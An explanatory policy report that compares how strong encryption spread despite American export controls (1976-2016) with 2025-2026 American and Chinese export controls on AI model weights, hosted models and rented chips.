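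Marketplaces such as OpenRouter record real requests, which makes their data more informative. Research that Björkegren cites found that the share of open models on one marketplace changed with their price and ability relative to closed models, which suggests that customers there treat the two as substitutes. But people who use a marketplace have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they are probably quicker than most to try a new model. The data also leave out anyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic or runs a model privately.

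Token counts are also a misleading measure of use because some models generate far more tokens than others for the same task. In Tunguz's test, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model used 1,143 tokens per task, while DeepSeek V4 Flash used 159. If each model did half the tasks, Qwen would produce 88% of the output tokens. Measuring use by spending instead would make cheap open models look less important than they are.

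Surveys of firms can pick up private use that doesn't appear in marketplace data. However, the manager who fills in the survey may not know which model is inside a product the firm has bought, and a firm that tried an open model once may count the same as one that relies on it every day. Use may also grow where a survey of office staff would miss it. In Interconnects, Lambert expects open models to gain ground mainly in repetitive automated work, where no employee talks to the model.

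Figures for AI use by country cover AI of every kind, so they do not show whether downloadable models are reaching people who could not otherwise use AI. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) describes open models that run on a personal computer as accessible to billions of people. This may be true of the smallest models, but the 6-to-12-month lag it gives applies to people with one of the best gaming graphics cards on the market. Someone with an old phone will usually get a better model from a hosting service if their internet connection is good. If it is poor, they may have to wait years for a model that runs on the phone.

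## How strong encryption spread, 1976 to 2016

Strong encryption has already spread from a few secretive organisations to ordinary phones, and AI models may only be starting to spread in the same way. Until the 1970s, governments and armed forces had strong encryption almost entirely to themselves. By the end of 2016, more than a billion people had it in a messaging app, and most of them had done nothing to get it. The American government spent much of those decades trying to slow its spread.

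### Keys and the cost of breaking them

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a secret number, which a computer stores as a string of ones and zeros, or bits. If the scrambling method (the cipher) has no flaw, an eavesdropper's best option is to try keys one by one until the message makes sense.

A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. The table shows how long it would take to try every key at 88 billion a second, the speed of a code-breaking machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, built in 1998. On average, finding the right key takes half that time.

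| Key length | Where people used it | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Export versions of 1990s web browsers | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | DES, the American standard from 1977 | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9.5 days |
| 80 bits | The Clipper chip of 1993 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 435,000 years |
| 128 bits | Full-strength web browsers | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^20 years |

The machine could only attack DES, so the other rows are rough estimates. But they show why governments and companies argued so much about the number of bits in a key. A longer key takes the user almost no extra effort and can make a message practically impossible to read without it.

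### Public-key cryptography, discovered twice

A long key is useful only if two people can share it safely. Before the 1970s, they had to send it ahead by courier or registered mail. A network of n users needs a separate key for each of its (n² − n)/2 pairs, which is nearly half a million keys for a thousand users. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) called key distribution a major barrier to moving business onto computer networks.

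The two Stanford researchers proposed that each user have two linked keys, one public and one private. Anyone can look up the public key and use it to encrypt a message to its owner. Only the private key can decrypt the message, and computing the private key from the public one would take impossibly long.

Diffie and Hellman did not yet have a good system of this kind, but they had a way for two people to agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper hears everything they send. Both people know a number x and a large prime number q. One picks a secret number a and sends the remainder when x^a is divided by q. The other picks a secret number b and sends the remainder for x^b. Each then raises the number received to the power of their own secret and takes the remainder again. Both get the same key, the remainder for x^(ab).

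With x = 5, q = 23, a = 4 and b = 3, the first person sends 4 and the second sends 10. Both then calculate 18, because 10^4 and 4^3 leave the same remainder when divided by 23. An eavesdropper could easily work backwards from numbers this small, but with numbers hundreds of digits long, this was infeasible for the computers of the time.

In April 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology supplied the missing system, RSA. The receiver picks two large primes, P and Q, and publishes their product N along with a number e. To send a message M, the sender calculates

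C = M^e mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. The receiver recovers M as C^d mod N, where d is a private number such that d × e leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (P − 1)(Q − 1). With P = 3, Q = 11, e = 3 and d = 7, the message 4 becomes 31, and the receiver turns 31 back into 4. Anyone who can split N into P and Q can work out d. This is much quicker than trying every key, so RSA needs longer keys than an ordinary cipher. Researchers first split a 512-bit N in 1999.

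The United States also adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, for unclassified government data. IBM had designed the cipher, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had modified it. DES uses one shared key, which makes it much faster than RSA. Programs therefore often use a public-key method only to agree on a key, then encrypt the message itself with a shared-key cipher such as DES.

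Diffie, Hellman and the RSA team didn't know that mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had made the same discoveries earlier. James Ellis, in *The History of Non-Secret Encryption*, recalls reading a wartime report on a telephone system in which the listener hid the speaker's voice by adding noise to the line, then subtracted the noise. The listener needed no secret from the speaker. Ellis realised that the same might be possible with written messages, and in January 1970 he circulated a proof that it was, but he couldn't find a practical method.

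His colleague Clifford Cocks (1973) described what was essentially RSA in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, later found the same key exchange as Diffie and Hellman and wrote it up in August 1976. GCHQ disclosed none of this until 1997, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

RSA became public less than three and a half years after Cocks wrote his note. Secrecy gave GCHQ a fairly short lead, because academics who had never seen the work solved the same problem.

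### PGP and the Clipper chip

Large companies bought encryption during the 1980s, but individuals had little they could use until June 1991, when the programmer Phil Zimmermann finished Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. Zimmermann (2021) says in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* that he sent it to a couple of friends and that it was on the internet the next day. By September 1992, volunteers had helped him produce a much stronger version in ten foreign languages.

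American law classed encryption software as a munition, and exporting it without a licence was a crime. PGP had been posted only on American sites, but foreigners could download it. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case in early 1996. By then the publicity had made PGP more popular. Zimmermann also recalls a retired NSA official telling him that the agency had particularly worried about the published source code, because it would teach many people to write such software. This account relies on Zimmermann's memory, but the worry was reasonable.

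In April 1993 the Clinton administration offered a compromise called Clipper, a chip designed by government engineers that would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let the police decrypt them. Every call would carry a block of data containing that call's key, encrypted with a second key specific to the chip. Under this arrangement, which became known as key escrow, two government agencies would each store half of the chip's key and release it for a lawful wiretap.

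AT&T had already announced a telephone device that used DES. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), the government persuaded the company to switch to Clipper and promised to buy many of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the DES version.

In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T's own research laboratory found a way to keep Clipper's encryption while shutting out the police. The receiving chip decrypted a call only if the block of data passed a check that was just 16 bits long, so a computer trying random blocks could expect to find one that passed after about 65,000 attempts. The receiving chip would accept this block, but the police could not use it.

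The plan was already unpopular. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history from a think tank that supports strong encryption, reports that only two of 320 responses to an official consultation were favourable and that 80% of Americans in one poll opposed the plan. Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without his discovery. Software was making encryption almost free, while Clipper required everyone to buy a chip. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists four other explanations for the failure of key escrow: the growth of public knowledge, legal challenges, conflict with Congress and companies' fear of losing foreign sales. It finds that earlier research has done little to establish how much each mattered.

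### Weak exports, the courts and the rule changes

Americans could legally use any encryption within the United States. A company needed a licence to sell it abroad, and the government usually refused one for keys longer than 40 bits, with some exceptions for financial software. Netscape and Microsoft therefore made two versions of their web browsers, one with 128-bit keys for North America and one with 40-bit keys for most other customers.

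The 40-bit version could stop a casual snoop only briefly. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit test message in three and a half hours with about 250 ordinary workstations. Companies that couldn't afford to make two versions also had a reason to sell the weak one to Americans.

Some researchers challenged the rules as limits on free speech. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked to export the textbook *Applied Cryptography* and a floppy disk of the source code printed in it. The State Department allowed the book and restricted the disk.

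Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley graduate student, sued for the right to publish a cipher he had written, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in his favour. Judge Fletcher wrote that the export rules amounted to licensing before publication. However, the court soon withdrew the ruling so a larger panel could hear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government then relaxed the rules, and in April 2000 the appeals court sent the case back to the lower court. The case put pressure on the government but never settled whether the export controls were constitutional.

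By then the government had been loosening its export controls for more than three years. A 1996 report by the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had called widespread use of encryption inevitable in the long run and recommended relaxing the controls gradually. That December the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved commercial encryption from the weapons list to the Commerce Department's list of controlled goods. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years, but only if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys.

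The government dropped that condition in September 1998. In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to sell encryption of any strength to foreign businesses and individuals. USIA (2000), a government information service, reported that sales to countries on the State Department's terrorism list, including Iran and North Korea, remained banned. Restrictions on sales to foreign governments also continued. Publishing free source code online became much easier, which removed most of the legal doubt around programs like PGP.

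### Evidence that the controls did not contain supply

Encryption at the 56-bit limit was out of date before the government fully allowed its export. In July 1998, EFF used its new machine to break a DES test message in 56 hours. The previous record, set by tens of thousands of computers working together over the internet, was 39 days. EFF had built the machine in under a year for less than $250,000, most of which went to one-time research and design.

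EFF was somewhat lucky, since the machine had tried only about a quarter of the possible keys. Rambus gives a slightly higher speed of 92 billion keys a second, but at either speed the average search would take almost five days. In January 1999 the machine and computers around the world together searched 240 billion keys a second and found another DES key in just under 23 hours (EFF, 1999).

American officials had maintained that cracking one DES message would take months on computer networks worth millions of dollars. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a small charity, built a machine that could do it in days. EFF published the complete design, but only as a printed book, because putting it on the internet might have broken the export rules.

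The experiment gave foreign customers a good reason to want encryption stronger than DES, and they could already get it. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of them used strong ciphers, usually with keys of 112 bits or longer. The number of foreign products had risen by 149 in about 18 months. The team had tried many of them over the years and judged them about as good, on average, as American ones.

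Some foreign companies built their business on selling stronger encryption than American companies could export. Brokat, a German firm, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in an American browser, and within about four years it had half of Europe's internet banking market. Baltimore Technologies sold a program that redirected a 40-bit browser's traffic through its own 128-bit encryption. In Australia, Eric Young wrote SSLeay, a free package for encrypting web traffic. It grew into OpenSSL, which much of the web later relied on.

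The survey is good evidence that a determined buyer could get strong encryption almost anywhere. It is much weaker evidence of what most people used, because a program with ten customers counted as much as a popular one. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 1996 government study which found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products were weaker than advertised. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned for looser controls, paid for part of the survey.

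In *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the 1999 survey at a time when officials were again asking for access to encrypted messages. They found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States, and 44% of the foreign ones were free. They gathered the list from blog readers, app stores and web searches, and called the total a lower bound. The foreign count was lower than in 1999, but this doesn't show that encryption had become harder to find, because downloads had replaced mail order and one good program could serve the whole world.

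The later survey also shows how hard it is to withdraw free software. After the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, other programmers continued developing it in at least three versions, based in France, Germany and Tanzania.

Schneier and colleagues say the 1999 survey showed that export controls did nothing to reduce the availability of encryption around the world. A count of products can't show this, because nobody knows how many there would have been without the controls. The controls may even have encouraged foreign companies by keeping American rivals out.

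### What the controls achieved and cost

According to Kehl and colleagues, the government's real aim was to delay the spread of strong encryption, which officials feared would make it harder to gather intelligence abroad. Allowing companies to export only weak encryption probably achieved this for several years. Most people never change the settings of the software they are given, so a 40-bit browser left their traffic readable to the NSA even when a stronger foreign product was available.

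Companies lost sales because of this delay, though nobody measured how much. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute forecast losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. The wide range suggests that the forecast was very uncertain, and the government lifted most of the controls less than two years later.

Export-grade encryption also caused a less expected security problem, which researchers revealed in March 2015. Web servers of the 1990s had to support both full-strength and export-grade encryption, and many still accepted the weaker kind long after anyone needed it. When a browser connects to a website, the two first agree on how to encrypt their traffic. The researchers showed that an attacker on the same network could interfere with this step and make the server use a 512-bit RSA key, which browsers on many Apple and Android devices wrongly accepted. The attacker could break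 the key within hours and then read passwords and other private data. The flaw, which the researchers called FREAK, affected connections to hundreds of thousands of websites or more.

Two months later, researchers announced a similar flaw, Logjam, in the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman had invented. An attacker could force the two sides of a connection to use a 512-bit prime. Many servers shared the same prime, so the attacker could do most of the work once and reuse it against all of them.

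Kehl and colleagues blame both flaws directly on the decision to have separate domestic and export versions. This is mostly fair, although server operators and browser makers had 15 years to remove the old code. The export rules were meant to make foreigners' messages easier to read, but they also left Americans vulnerable to criminals long after the rules had ended.

The harm officials had feared from strong encryption was slow to appear, at least in wiretaps. In 2010, American investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never stopped them getting the evidence. Blaze explains that police could usually find the readable text, or the key, on one of the computers involved. But these figures are from before phones and messaging apps began to encrypt everything by default. They also leave out foreign intelligence, which was the main reason for the export controls.

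### From legal export to everyday default

Most web pages and private messages stayed unencrypted for more than a decade after January 2000. Banks and shops used HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, to protect passwords and card numbers, but most other sites didn't use it. To use HTTPS, a site needs a certificate, a file that browsers use to check the site's identity. Owners usually had to buy one, install it by hand and remember to renew it.

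Encrypting email was harder still. In 1999 Alma Whitten and J. D. Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt a message with PGP, and most failed. PGP had been free for eight years by then, so neither its price nor the law kept ordinary users away.

Large companies began to take over this work from their users. Google made HTTPS the default for Gmail in 2010. More companies followed after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about the agency's mass surveillance. In September 2014 Apple announced that its phones would encrypt stored data by default, and Google said the same about Android a few days later. James Comey, then director of the FBI, objected that this would let people "place themselves beyond the law".

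Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, opened to the public in December 2015. It issues free certificates, which servers can obtain and renew automatically. At the time, about 40% of the pages that Firefox users loaded came over HTTPS. In October 2016 the share passed half for the first time. Let's Encrypt was not the only cause, because the share was already rising, but it removed the main cost for small sites.

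WhatsApp finished switching on end-to-end encryption for its billion users in April 2016. Only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so WhatsApp can't read the messages. The system relies on a modern form of the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman published in 1976. Users only had to update the app, and the system reached far more people than PGP had in 25 years.

The export controls explain only part of this wait. They kept strong encryption out of many products while engineers were building the early web, and Blaze thinks this has affected the internet ever since. But the last 16 years of the wait came after the government had lifted most of the restrictions. The main obstacles then were cost, inconvenience and a lack of interest, which a few large companies and one free service eventually overcame.

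A working public-key system appeared within a year of the idea's publication. Free software for private messages appeared after about 15 years, and everyday use came after nearly 40.

| Stage | Private messages | Web traffic | Years after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of the idea | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | The same paper | 0 |
| Free software | PGP, June 1991 | SSLeay, 1995 | About 15 and 19 |
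| Legal export from the United States at full strength | January 2000 | January 2000 | 23 |
| Everyday default | WhatsApp, April 2016 | Half of pages loaded in Firefox, October 2016 | 39 and 40 |

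## Export controls on AI and encryption compared

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, handles export controls on AI. Under an earlier name, it lifted most of the American export controls on encryption in January 2000. Since January 2025 the department has tried to control model weights, then access to models on a developer's servers, and most recently the renting of AI chips. China has drafted controls of its own. A common objection to all these controls, that AI will escape them just as encryption did, is probably right about models anyone can already download but a poor guide to the stages before a model can be downloaded.

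### The 2025 rule on closed weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it dealt with chips, but it also required a licence to send the weights of the largest closed models to any other country. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. That threshold is about 26 times the compute Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek later used for V3.2-Exp.

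The rule exempted closed models below that limit and all open-weight models, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. The exemption for open-weight models was practical, because a licence cannot keep a file inside the country when anyone in the world can download it.

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the exemption for open weights left most open-source AI development outside the controls. Groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation also wanted the government to address open models, according to Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025). The control on closed weights still had a purpose, because a foreign company that obtained the weights of the best closed model would gain whatever lead that model had over the best published one. A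 senior official told reporters that American models were 6 to 18 months ahead of China's. DeepSeek published R1 a week later, and estimates of how far it trailed range from six weeks to about eight months, so the lead that the control protected may have been smaller than the official thought.

In May 2025, after protests from companies and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody found out whether it would have worked. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS did not formally remove the category for model weights until November 2026.

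### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government next tried to control a service. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it abruptly switched off both models for all customers, including Americans (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

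The order treated using a model on someone else's server as an export of that model. This stretches the ordinary meaning of "export", because the weights never leave the developer's machines and the customer abroad receives only text. American law already treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even within the United States. But a customer who asks Fable 5 to fix a program learns almost nothing about how to build Fable 5, so the government would have had to argue that the model's help was the controlled technology.

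The controls lasted less than four weeks. They had gone by 9 July, when FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, mentioned their removal.

The controls probably did little to stop attackers in that time. Only selected organisations could use Mythos 5, and Fable 5 had safeguards that blocked advanced hacking requests. According to an article in Lawfare, which covers national security law, export controls on a model of this kind could be justifiable because a hostile user who got past the safeguards might do real damage to banks or infrastructure. That risk would be a better reason for restricting access until Anthropic had fixed a known weakness than for cutting off vetted organisations that were using Mythos 5 to repair their own software.

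The order did show that a government can cut off worldwide access to a closed model almost at once, which no government could ever do with PGP.

### China's draft of October 2026

Chinese officials were also considering controls that summer. According to CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, with options as strict as a ban on public release. FDD describes a proposal with simple licences for weaker models and closer monitoring of stronger ones.

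The draft that two ministries published on 16 October was much milder. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. Companies may not export banned technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The proposed bans cover AI systems that generate and mutate malicious code, and large models trained on what China classes as core national data. The restricted list includes AI tools that help find software flaws. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the restricted list also includes the core technology of any large model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

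**Published weights.** The controls would not apply to technology that is already public through an open-source release or an academic paper, according to an announcement by 商务部 (2026), the Chinese Commerce Ministry. A company would need a licence to publish a new model above the limits, but the government would grant it automatically. A ministry spokesperson told the state news agency that approval would come more or less as soon as the company filed (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*).

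Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, but the versions that are already public are exempt. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, is under the size limit but in the world's top ten, and it is also exempt because it is already public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is over the size limit and closed, so Baidu would need a licence to share its weights with a foreign company.

China's draft would let foreigners keep using even restricted models through APIs, websites and apps, or run lightweight versions on their own devices. A Chinese company would need a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but the licence would be automatic in lower-risk cases, such as the company's own foreign cloud. The American order of June, by contrast, had treated ordinary use of a hosted model as an export.

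**Legal status.** The October text is a draft. The ministry took comments until 15 November, and the controls take effect only with a final version of the catalogue. Although the rest is not yet in force, one part has applied since 16 October and requires a company, until the final version takes effect, to register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for foreign use or comes under foreign control. The company must name the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price.

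Registration does not seem to have delayed open releases. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and completed open releases and foreign licensing, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, so this was not new permission to operate abroad. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. That model is Kimi K3 with more post-training, so it is also over the size limit.

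Even an automatic licence would give the government advance notice of every major release and a procedure it could later tighten. The ban on malicious-code technology might also affect general models such as GLM-5.3, which can build working attacks, because officials could argue that publishing one amounts to exporting a banned technology. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS describes the draft as a sign of a possible shift in China's long-standing support for open-weight models.

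China also has reasons to keep open releases going. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes them as part of a national strategy, partly a hedge against American limits on computing power. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* considers it unlikely that the Communist Party will stop open releases for fear of dissidents using the models, because anyone who wants to reach a large Chinese audience online has to pass identity checks and surveillance whatever model they use. A serious cyberattack with a Chinese model would probably be a stronger motive to stop them, since the ministry justified the draft by citing the danger of malicious code.

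### The American rule on rented chips

Since 2022 the United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions, according to the agency's press release (BIS, 2026).

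An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides a lot of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it handles at a time. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s.

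At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would need nearly five months to train a model like DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The rule therefore does not affect customers with modest needs, and mainly affects companies that want to train models close to the frontier. Data centres count together if their operators link them to work as one. A customer could perhaps rent chips at several unlinked sites, but running a single large training job across them would be difficult.

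BIS also added licence requirements for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it suspected that chips were reaching China through those countries. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. It is too early to see any effect on models.

### Copies and foreign suppliers

The encryption argument has four premises: that copies cost nothing, that foreign suppliers can provide whatever one country withholds, that the law protects publication as speech, and that restrictions hurt law-abiding people more than criminals.

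Copying a model costs almost nothing once its weights are public. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would take about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

Before a model's weights are published, outsiders can use it but cannot copy it, and distillation transfers only part of its ability. The encryption program PGP had no such stage, because people needed a copy to use it. That copy also ran on a home computer, whereas Kimi K3 needs a server.

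AI clearly has foreign suppliers too. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of tokens in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. Token counts overstate the share of models that write long answers, but hardly enough to explain so much growth.

In July 2026, less than a month after the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) described Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws. That comparison does not extend to hacking in general, since in the American government's tests GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview at turning known flaws into attacks. A foreign company that lost access to Fable 5 in June could find a decent substitute for everyday programming, but an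 attacker could not yet download a substitute for the hacking abilities that most worried the government.

Open-weight AI also has fewer major suppliers than encryption did. In 1999, researchers found encryption products in 35 countries outside the United States, so no single government could have shut off the supply. Most of the leading open-weight models of 2026 come from a handful of Chinese companies. By Raschka's figures for early December, if the Chinese government had blocked its companies' latest releases, the rest of the world would have had to use models about three months older.

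Governments can also put more pressure on a company than on a lone programmer who has already posted his code. Manus, a Chinese start-up known for its AI agent, moved its headquarters and key staff to Singapore in 2025, and that December Meta announced that it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. 荣 reports that China's government forbade the purchase the following April and that Manus had abandoned it by August. The American investigation of Phil Zimmermann only made PGP more popular.

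### Are weights speech?

In the 1990s, the American government's attempts to require licenses for publishing encryption code led to free-speech challenges under the First Amendment. An appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein in 1999, reasoning that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court stressed that it was not calling all software speech, and it soon withdrew the ruling. But another appeals court reached a similar conclusion about source code in April 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, and that decision stood.

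In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech. There are reasonable arguments that they are. Developers publish weights partly to share what they have learned, and other researchers study and alter them. The Junger decision protected source code even though source code also makes a computer do something. Requiring permission before publication is also the kind of restriction that American courts distrust most.

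However, nobody can read weights as a programmer reads code. They are billions or trillions of numbers that a computer set during training, and no person chose them to express anything. Someone who reads the file can't tell what the model does without running it. This makes weights more like a compiled program, or even a piece of equipment, than like the cipher Bernstein wanted to discuss with other mathematicians.

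Winning this point might not be enough for a developer. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. A judge could apply the same reasoning to a model that breaks into networks, as long as the government kept the restriction narrow.

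Vagle argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not courts would require them. The Supreme Court described such protections in a 1965 film censorship case, where the censor had to decide within a short, fixed time and go to court to justify a refusal. A similar system for weights might still let officials stop a dangerous release, but it would make it harder for them to delay a release indefinitely by ignoring the application. Officials would also need people who could test a large model quickly.

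Even a clear victory for free speech would help AI spread less than it helped encryption. A competent reader of the textbook in Phil Karn's case could type in the code and have a strong cipher. Papers about AI are just as clearly speech, but a reader of the best paper about a frontier model would still have to pay to train it.

The First Amendment does not bind the Chinese government, but it could matter if the United States tried to stop Americans from downloading Chinese weights. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a ban on open-weight models is feasible. A ban would probably work on large companies and hosting firms, which have a lot to lose, but hardly affect people who share files privately.

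### Who bears the cost

The June order mostly hurt law-abiding people. It cut off every paying customer from Fable 5 but didn't affect criminals who had never had access to Mythos 5. The export rules of the 1990s had a similar effect when they led companies to sell Americans browsers with weak encryption.

Restrictions can hinder attackers while no open equivalent exists. In the 1990s, criminals who wanted strong encryption could download PGP for free, so browsers with weak encryption inconvenienced only people who obeyed the rules or never changed their software. In June 2026, nobody could download a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro came close about five months later. Until then, Anthropic's limits on who could use Mythos 5 kept it from criminals as well as from many honest companies. Once an open model matches the restricted one, the argument from the 1990s applies fully,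 and the restriction most hurts people who would have kept to the terms anyway.

Restrictions can also send customers to foreign suppliers permanently. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority, because otherwise most of the world will build on Chinese models. American software companies made a similar argument against the encryption controls. The argument is stronger for AI in one respect, because developers and researchers adapt whichever open model is best and then tend to stay with its successors, which suit their existing tools and habits. However, an American open-weight model would be as hard to recall after release as a Chinese one.

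### Where the comparison breaks down

The most important difference is that a frontier AI model takes far more resources to create than encryption software. Activists in the 1990s printed a working RSA program on T-shirts, and Bernstein wrote his cipher as a graduate student. A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy 100,000 H100s for about a month. At $2 an hour for each chip, it would cost around $140 million before salaries, data and failed experiments. GCHQ could not keep public-key cryptography to itself because a few academics had the same idea, but a developer with the same ideas as Anthropic would still need enormous computing power to build a model like Fable 5.

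This barrier falls as training gets cheaper, so the fixed limit of 10^26 operations in both the American rule of 2025 and the Chinese draft will miss a growing number of capable models. The Chinese draft's alternative test, a place in the world's top ten, avoids this problem, but companies and officials could keep disputing the ranking.

Encryption also mainly protects the person who uses it. It can harm others by hiding a crime, but it does not break into computer systems. A model that builds attacks can help a stranger damage a hospital's network, though it can also help the hospital find its weak points first. Opponents of encryption controls could argue that delay made almost everyone less secure, and could cite the broken export-grade ciphers as evidence. Some delay in the spread of hacking models, however, could make people safer.

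Encryption software had no API stage at which a company could watch what users did. The Clipper chip was an attempt to create similar oversight, and it failed partly because people could get encryption without it. AI companies have this oversight by default, and millions of customers accept it because the best models are not available any other way. It helps considerably in preventing misuse, but it also lets companies and governments see people's work, which Clipper's opponents would have strongly opposed.

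玉渊谭天 argues for openness in a post, saying that testing a model costs far less than training one, so open weights let researchers and governments everywhere look for dangers without relying on the leading companies. Cryptographers have long preferred published ciphers for much the same reason. But a cipher's users have every reason to switch when a researcher finds a flaw in it, whereas finding that an open model is good at building attacks gives would-be attackers a reason to keep it.

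Ciphers can last for decades. Nobody has found a practical way to break the 128-bit cipher in the 1992 version of PGP, so a person who downloaded it then had in effect caught up with governments permanently. DES held up less well because its key was too short from the start. AI models become outdated much faster. A gaming PC can now run a model better than GPT-4, and the best open-weight model of June 2026 was no longer the best by the end of July. The Chinese Commerce Ministry expects this and has promised to remove outdated technology from its list, according to its answers to journalists in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

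Someone who wants to compete with the frontier has to keep getting new models, so a control that slows each release can continue to have an effect. This continuing effect does not help if the danger comes from a fixed level of ability, because an old model that has reached that level never loses it.

### What controls can still delay

Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Evidence from 2026 gives a rough idea of how long controls at each chokepoint might delay the spread of AI capabilities.

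| Stage | What a government can control | Rough delay | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Sale and rental of chips | 3 to 6 months each time a follower's computing power halves | Chips from elsewhere, better methods, distillation |
| Closed model on the developer's servers | Who may use it | 4 to 7 months for hacking, counted from the model's release | An equally good open-weight model |
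| Weights ready to publish | Permission to release them | About 3 months if only China stopped its companies | A release in another country |
| Published weights that need a server | Hosting firms and data centres | Small for anyone with money | A smaller model with the same ability |
| Weights on personal computers | Almost nothing | None | |

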